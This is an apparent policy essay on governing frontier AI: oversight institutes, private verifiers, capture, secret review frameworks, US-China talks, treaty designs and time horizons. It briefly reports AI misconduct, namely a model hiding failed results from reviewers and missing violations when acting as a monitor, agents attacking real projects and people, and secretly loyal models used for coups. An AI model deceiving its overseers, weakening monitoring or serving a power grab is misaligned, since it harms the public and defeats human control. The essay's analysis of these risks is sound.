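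Money is not the main obstacle. If each person costs $250,000 a year in pay, pensions and office space, 300 people would cost $75 million a year, close to AISI's annual budget before the increase. Doubling the cost per person to compete for better staff would bring the total to $150 million, the price of renting 100,000 chips for a month. The estimate excludes computing and overseeing internal deployment, which would require some inspectors to work inside companies all year.

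### Pay and expertise

Finding 200 people who can do the job would be harder. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the civil service but well below what a leading developer pays senior researchers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has nevertheless recruited well. Its staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it advertises its computing resources and early access to models as reasons to join.

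Some people will accept lower pay for interesting work they think matters, but an institute that needs hundreds of staff probably cannot rely on this. The United States already lets several financial regulators pay more than ordinary government departments, because those regulators compete with banks for staff. The same exception would make sense for an AI institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, for example by making them lead the government's adoption of AI.

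### Access at the developers' discretion

Skilled examiners can do little without access to the models. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation as "because they're American companies". Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

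*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the White House reversed its request after 17 days. A developer could easily release a model during an interruption of that length. AISI had no legal way to insist on testing, and the developers were free to do what Washington asked.

Even in normal times, AISI lacks some of the information it needs. Its researchers do not learn how developers train the leading models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A British law could require developers to give AISI access before selling a model in Britain. A developer might then launch later in Britain or not at all, so the requirement would put more pressure on developers if the European Union or other large markets imposed it too.

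### Using AI to examine AI

AI can reduce the number of examiners needed, and both METR and Anthropic have used it to read more transcripts than any human team could have. Inspectors then have to measure how reliable the AI checker is, for example by planting known violations among the records. Suppose they plant 100, and the checker finds 90 of them and 45 real ones. The best estimate of the number of real violations is 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50, so the checker probably missed about five. The estimate will be too low if real violations are better disguised than planted ones, which is likely when a model is trying to deceive.

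AI checkers may also judge danger differently from experts. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm and gave them to about 30 frontier models. The models' ratings of how serious each question was differed significantly from the experts' ratings, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually still answered it. A checker with the same weakness might notice a problem and let it through, so people should at least decide how serious each kind of finding is.

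### Licensed private verifiers

Scale developed that test, DualChem, with CAISSI. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" to give the whole government the capacity to examine AI. He added that officials would have to analyse the results and make the decisions.

Some people would give private organisations a larger role. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of serious failures, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that let dangerous models through. In 2025 a Californian bill, SB 813, would have given developers some protection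 from lawsuits if a licensed private body had certified their models, but it stalled in committee.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a more modest version for Britain. AISI would help define what a competent examiner must be able to do, and the UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies laboratories and inspectors, would certify the firms that met the standard. Government departments could then hire from a list of certified firms. New firms could use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, instead of building their own. The scheme would take AISI beyond its present remit, so ministers would have to agree to it.

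Private firms can pay market salaries and expand quickly, which would ease the shortage of examiners. But the developer pays the examiner, so a firm that reports too many problems may lose the contract to one that reports fewer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

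There is good experimental evidence from another industry on how to make auditors report accurately. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had some readings rechecked. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

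The same approach should work at least partly for AI. A regulator could collect the fees, choose the verifier and repeat some of its tests. Random assignment would be less effective with only a handful of competent firms, which would often have worked with the same developers before. Ownership is another problem. Meta, which trains its own large models, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. The government would also need skilled examiners to repeat the tests, so private verifiers could add to an institute like AISI but not replace it.

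### Capture by industry

Even an office that takes no money from developers can end up serving their interests, a problem economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this happens because each company has much more at stake in a regulator's decisions than any member of the public does, and so works harder to influence them.

An AI regulator would be particularly exposed to influence from developers. It would probably recruit from them, and some of its staff would hope to return to them. As long as developers gave it access voluntarily, it would also have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The laboratory will not regulate either company, and the credits may help it do valuable work. But a minister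 considering a tough rule for developers would know how much the laboratory depended on these two companies.

Barring examiners from owning shares, and making them wait before joining a company they have examined, would reduce these conflicts, but a long wait would put off good applicants. Publication is probably more useful, because it lets outsiders notice if an office keeps giving lenient verdicts. AISI publishes a good deal, but The Star reports that it keeps much of its research private.

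### Political control and the secret framework

Governments can abuse their control of AI too, and an office close to the head of government offers less protection against this. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute inconvenient findings. Others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, but outsiders will struggle to tell because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped.

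The administration has been just as secretive about its framework for reviewing models before release, which it had still not published by 10 September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were confused about the list of "trusted partners" that can use the most advanced models early.

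Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, and said it could not release any part of them. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions.

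Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But this does not explain why the public cannot know who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal. A government could publish those rules and keep the test questions secret.

Like Conner, the non-profit objects that officials now choose who can release and use models, and it stresses that neither Congress nor the public oversees those choices. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the administration has a record of using regulatory power to play companies off against one another. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, and its claim that the framework has no legal authority at all probably goes too far, since a president can ask officials to run a voluntary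 programme. The complaint is much stronger if companies believe the government will punish them for staying out, as they had reason to after Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June.

### AI-enabled seizures of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a much worse abuse, the illegal seizure of power. A leader who attempts this has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the leader would no longer need their cooperation.

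Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, and the loyalty could persist as the government and army adopted the model and its successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning that nobody else could match.

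This is still a forecast, and it depends on AI systems becoming good enough to replace most of the people whose help a coup requires. But it makes controls harder to design, because limiting a dangerous model to a few approved users reduces the risk of misuse by criminals while increasing the advantage of whoever approves the users. A government that took over the leading developers to keep their models safe would have the same advantage on a much larger scale.

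Some critics think strict controls are a mistake. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and probably make society less safe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for instance with better cyber defences, and warn that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. Resilience is clearly worth building, as Hugging Face showed when it used an open-weight model against its attackers. It would help less against an attack too fast for anyone to survive and learn from. Leaving developers alone would not spread power very widely either, because a few companies already own the most capable models.

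A better response is to distinguish the power to stop a model from the power to use it. An office that can only order a shutdown cannot direct the model's agents against its opponents. It could still favour one company by stopping its rivals, so the law should require it to treat equally dangerous models alike. Davidson and colleagues also recommend forbidding models from helping with a coup, auditing them independently for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful models so that no single group has them all.

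### Courts, legislatures and divided authority

Courts can check an oversight body if companies and citizens can bring cases. In a freedom-of-information case, an American judge can read the documents in private and decide whether the government has good reasons to withhold them. A developer ordered to withdraw a model should have the right to a quick hearing before a judge who can likewise see the secret evidence.

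Legislatures can set the criteria, control the budget and question the people in charge. They can also make powers expire, so that the government must justify them again every few years. Committees will sometimes need to see information that the public cannot. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already lets a few members of Parliament examine secret material, and a similar arrangement could cover frontier models.

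Dividing authority means that no single official can both make and approve a decision. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister and a senior judge must both approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. In an emergency the minister can act first, but the warrant lapses unless the judge approves it within three working days. An order to stop a training run could follow the same procedure. If the judge overturned the order after three days, a developer renting 100,000 chips would have paid about $14 million for idle chips, a tolerable loss given that the government could act at once.

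Divided authority is less secure in practice than in law. The NRC has five commissioners with staggered terms, and no more than three may come from one party, but Trump dismissed one commissioner in 2025 without giving a specific reason. Judges can also become too compliant. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that approves secret surveillance refused 11 of about 33,900 requests, although it made the government change some of the others. Congress later let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. A judge reviewing an order to stop a model would need such a lawyer, as well as a technical adviser who works for neither the government nor the developer.

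## Agreement between states

Even a well-staffed regulator, backed by careful judges, has power only within its country's jurisdiction. People who want an international agreement on AI usually argue that developers can move abroad, that models cross borders, and that a country that restrains its companies may fall behind one that does not.

### Why national control may not be enough

The claim about moving abroad is the weakest, and the threat to leave is probably more useful for lobbying than as a plan. A developer could move its engineers in a day, but not its data centres. To escape American law, it would need roughly 100 megawatts of electricity in another country to run 100,000 chips, and for many destinations it would also need an American export licence for the chips. The EU's AI Act would still apply to any general-purpose model it offered in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

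Models are much harder to keep inside a border. Anyone can download an open-weight model from another country, and an agent can do damage wherever there is an internet connection. In July 2026, AISI, a British government body, was running American models in a hacking exercise when the models acted against real people online. A country with perfect control over its own developers would still be exposed to models built in other countries.

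Whether a country should worry about falling behind depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the race is. In the game described earlier for two developers, a player gets 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for slowing down alone. Suppose the players are now two governments, and that if either of them races there is a chance *r* that people lose control of AI, an outcome worth −20 to both. A government that races alone can then expect

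4 × (1 − *r*) − 20 × *r* = 4 − 24*r*.

This is less than 3 once *r* is above 1/24, or about 4%. Above that level, neither government wants to race if the other is slowing down, though each would still race if the other did. The problem is then mostly trust. If *r* is 10%, a government should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 39% chance that the other will too. If *r* is 5%, it needs to be 83% sure.

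These numbers are invented, but they suggest that governments which fear AI more need less proof that the others are complying, and that inspections cannot sustain an agreement if one side does not believe in the danger. A government that puts *r* near zero, as Trump seems to when he calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, would do better by racing whatever the others did.

An agreement would not have to be global to be useful. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters in its dataset and China had 15%, although the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total. Most frontier developers are also in these two countries. If both countries agreed, and the few places that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines cooperated, they could restrain nearly everyone able to train a frontier model today. As training got cheaper,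 the agreement would cover a smaller share of those able to train such a model.

### The United States and China in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. AI safety was on the agenda at the first meeting, in Beijing, but the two sides signed nothing on it. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), the US trade representative said chip export controls had not come up. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more generous, crediting the visit with helping to make the handling of AI issues more pragmatic.

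Trump lowered expectations before the next meeting, in Washington on 24 September. He wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports. But two days later, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

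The White House added that the countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). In China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other.

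The White House's name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, can mislead because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. He thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. A "super intelligence incident" could therefore involve an ordinary model. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term, but two months later Chinese state media were still reporting his remarks as being about "artificial intelligence".

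Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *China Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in the city that day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

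Some outlets nevertheless reported a new agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), for example, relied on an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi thought guardrails, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails. Without confirmation from Beijing, it is safer to treat his remarks as his description of a shared opinion than as evidence of an agreement.

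The same caution applies to military AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not include this either, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The promise could also be kept with little human control, since an officer who approved a strike every 30 seconds would be "involved". A narrower commitment is better documented. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement.

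The only results from 2026 that both governments have confirmed are therefore a dialogue and a channel. Rivalry over chips has continued. The United States tightened its restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Stan reported in September that Beijing had described the American industry's proposal to slow down as fearmongering. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

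### The main designs

Proposals for agreement between states range from a shared sentence about human control to the threat of attacking each other's data centres.

| Design | What states would promise | How others would find a breach | Penalty | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | To keep people in control of AI | They mostly would not | Embarrassment | Almost any conduct fits the words |
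| Incident hotline | To warn each other of dangerous incidents | The victim notices harm that nobody reported | Loss of trust | A government can pass on only what it knows |
| Red lines | Never to build or use certain systems | Leaks, spying or an incident | Often none | A breach may show only after the harm |
| Inspectorate | To declare large clusters and training runs, and admit inspectors | Inspectors check the declarations | A report to other states, then perhaps sanctions | The strongest states would have to accept inspection |
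| Cap on training | Not to train above a set size | Chip tracking, inspections and spying | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | It also requires limits on research |
| Deterrence | Nothing | Spying | Sabotage | It could start a war by mistake |

A statement of shared principles is the easiest kind of agreement for states to sign. The Manchester Compact may turn out to be little more than that unless its signatories add duties that others can check. Such statements can still help states reach a stricter agreement later, because officials who have agreed on a general aim have a reason to keep meeting.

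A hotline is more practical. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries set up a direct line the following year. But a hotline doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

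A worse problem with AI incidents is that the government being asked for an explanation may not yet know what happened. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have seen an attack coming from American computers and might have called Washington on 11 July to ask why. Nobody there could have told them, because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July. For those nine days, an honest American answer would have sounded like a lie. The channel would be far more useful if each country first required its own developers to report serious alerts quickly.

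Red lines are prohibitions on particular systems or uses. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments now look certain to miss.

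A red line on AI self-improvement is difficult to word. If AI writes most of a developer's code and a manager approves the next training run, it is not clear whether the model has improved itself with human approval or the approval is a formality. Compliance is even harder to check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 drew about as clear a red line as states have managed, with a complete ban on developing or stockpiling such weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

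### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's accounts. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb.

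An AI agency could work similarly. States would declare their chips and training runs, and inspectors would check the declarations by the methods described earlier. The accounting would be less reliable than it is for nuclear material. Eight missing kilograms of plutonium are a bad sign whatever the explanation, but inspectors could not tell from a correct count of chips whether they were being used to predict the weather or to train a dangerous model. Someone could also copy a finished model without causing a discrepancy in anyone's accounts.

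An AI agency would need to avoid the IAEA's failure in Iraq. Inspectors checked the country's declared nuclear material through the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it on a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA adopted a protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. An AI agency would face much the same problem with undeclared data centres.

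In North Korea the inspectors did their job well, but their agency had no power to act on what they found. Their samples in 1992 suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the government refused to let them into two suspected waste sites, the agency could only report this to the UN Security Council. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would be in a worse position, because the United States and China could each veto any penalty against themselves.

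The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept the inspections that everyone else must. The biggest difference is that an AI agency could not exempt the leading states, because it would then miss nearly all the frontier developers. It would have to begin with the two countries least accustomed to foreign inspection, so the treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide to what it would involve than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

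### What nuclear arms control achieved

In 1946 the United States proposed the first and most ambitious plan, an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work. The plan failed when the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs until the system was running.

The first major treaty followed in 1963, 18 years after the first bomb. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It did not ban underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In 1972 the two countries limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

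The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to let inspectors into each other's missile bases until 1987, 42 years after the first atomic bomb. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides had carried out 328 by early 2023.

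Inspections made it possible to cut nuclear weapons without relying on trust, though they did not cause the end of the Cold War. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025. Inspection is the hard part of such an agreement, and a limit on AI training would need inspectors inside data centres from the beginning.

The penalties for breaking nuclear arms treaties were weak. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and after five years of argument the United States left the treaty. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which expired in February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they declared that nobody could win a nuclear war but announced no arms-control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced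 to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### A treaty capping training

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published one of the most detailed draft treaties so far. Under its draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored runs of 10²² FLOP or more. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap is about a twentieth of that. Developers could keep running existing models.

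Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and would take almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 29 days. There is therefore a good reason to set the limit this low, but it would also cover a great many universities and ordinary companies.

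Treaty members would look for breaches by tracking chips, inspecting facilities and using their intelligence services. They could respond to a breach with sanctions and, as a last resort, by disabling or destroying the offender's computing facilities. Such a treaty would give members far more power to act than the IAEA has. But a member might hesitate to attack a nuclear power over a disputed training run, and a country that expected others to hesitate would have less reason to comply.

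MIRI's draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, because more efficient training methods would gradually make a fixed cap ineffective. This ban is probably the draft's most vulnerable part. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely largely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to learn what a few mathematicians were working on. Many scientists would also object strongly to governments forbidding ideas.

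China would have a further complaint, similar to the Soviet one in 1946, that a freeze would leave its developers behind American ones for as long as the treaty lasted. The United States might have to offer something in return, such as access to the best existing models, but it has been restricting China's access to chips. MIRI concedes that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

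Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google and Wang founded Scale AI. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival close to dominating the world through AI, and that this threat would deter each state from seeking such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed.

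In their account, a state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if these failed. They want governments to make these steps clear in advance, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The idea has the great advantage of needing no signed agreement or trust, and governments may well think this way already. But nuclear deterrence worked partly because everyone could recognise a nuclear attack. Governments have no agreed sign that an AI project is about to give its owner dominance, so they might strike too early out of fear or too late out of complacency. If a developer's small team made the breakthrough with better algorithms, its rivals might see nothing.

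Gentle sabotage may also achieve very little, since a developer can restart a crashed training run from a saved copy. To cause a long delay, the attacker would have to wreck chips or power supplies, which is much more likely to bring retaliation. A state could also easily blame a rival for an accident. Investigators with access to OpenAI's records could not establish what had stopped so many of its agents at once on 12 July. A government that lost an important training run in the same way during a crisis might not wait for an investigation before blaming a rival.

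Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement, though fear of sabotage might help to produce one. A government worried about an attack on its data centres would have good reason to let a rival's inspectors see that the centres were harmless.

### The United Nations

Many countries would have no part in a deal between the United States and China, but they can be heard at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to write a yearly report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. It also created a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

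Neither body can inspect a developer or order a state to do anything, and the resolution that created them excludes military AI. The panel could still help governments accept the same estimate of the danger, which would make it easier for them to agree on limits. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has played a similar role since 1988, although emissions kept rising for decades after its first report. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, so it may be among the hardest governments to persuade.

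## Whether controls can be in place in time

Burnham's Manchester Compact would not be ready for signature until November 2027, and King Charles wanted means of control "before it is all too late". People who share the King's worry usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AI's abilities are nearing a level that present oversight cannot handle.
2. Adequate controls take years to build.
3. AI will reach that level before the controls are ready.
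4. Nobody can add the controls afterwards.

Someone who accepts all four should want governments to start at once, even with imperfect rules. But someone could believe that AI is becoming dangerous quickly and still think a hurried law would make things worse.

### AISI's letter

The main official evidence that oversight is falling behind is the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who run the institute. Burnham relied on it when he spoke of a tipping point the next day. They wrote that fully automated recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

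AI companies already use AI to develop their next models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, research would be only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with work that people lead, so METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is better evidence of the overall effect. Still, AI's share of the work rose very quickly, from under 1% to 26% in six months.

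The letter also covers hacking. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving even faster, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that nobody knew how to ensure that a model consistently did what its developers intended, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that present techniques could make more capable systems safe. They expected people to become less able to monitor AI as it took over more of its own development.

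AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, suggests how monitoring might weaken. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed and, oddly, in 51% when it could read the chain of thought. It may have accepted excuses in the reasoning, like those Mythos 5 had made for attacking a real software project.

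In the letter's more cautious conclusion, De Zoete and Burnikell say they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them if nothing changes. Burnham read the caveat out to the Liaison Committee. The conclusion supports the first premise but gives no date, so it cannot show whether controls will come too late.

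### How long a task AI agents can complete

The usual measure of AI agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and times them. A task's length is the average (geometric mean) time of those who succeed, as *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains. METR then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

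GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by January 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's updated figures that it was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The paper predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. AISI's letter suggests that growth had not slowed by late 2026, at least for hacking.

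*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The time horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would be about 160 hours, or four working weeks, in December 2026.

Some forecasters have underestimated this progress. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* projected that agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. By early 2026, the WeirdML horizon was close to a working week, though on different problems. A METR researcher made predictions for 2026 on 14 January. By February, the researcher thought the ones about software were "much too conservative", according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

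A time horizon based on a 50% success rate can also exaggerate what agents can do, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. The Attack Surface points out that the measurements are becoming less reliable as the horizon grows, because it is hard to assemble enough tasks that take people several days.

### Whether progress will compound

The newsletter The Attack Surface describes interviews with AI researchers about recursive self-improvement. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected present trends to continue until AI could do the work of human AI researchers. They agreed that AI can improve AI development, but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process.

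Whether controls can be in place in time depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose a developer takes six months to build its next model, each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each requires 1.2 times as much research as the one before. Each model then takes 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 times as long as the last, so the developer needs 6 months, then 4.8, then 3.8. Even an endless series of models would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months. But if each model required 1.8 times as much research, the times would be 6 months, 7.2 and 8.6, and progress would slow even though AI was helping more and more.

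In practice, shortages of chips and slow experiments would stop the first series long before it became endless. Nobody has a good measurement of how quickly the research gets harder. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July called the effect on progress hard to predict (letter reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable", but warns that it could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

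### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for these models. The Act became law in 2024, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. In that time, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would grow about 500-fold, and one that doubled every 4.8 months about 9,000-fold.

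Other governments have been quicker.

| Measure | Proposed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, fines for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| China's rules for generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
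| Britain's Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 days |

California's figure understates how long the state took, because its legislature had already spent most of 2024 on the bill that the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, the state took 23 months. China was fast because existing regulators could issue the rules without a legislative vote. The table includes no British AI law because the government that promised one in July 2024 has still not introduced a bill.

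Emergency orders are quicker still. The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models three days after their release. But an order can come too late if officials need a second disaster to convince them. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash, more than four months after the first.

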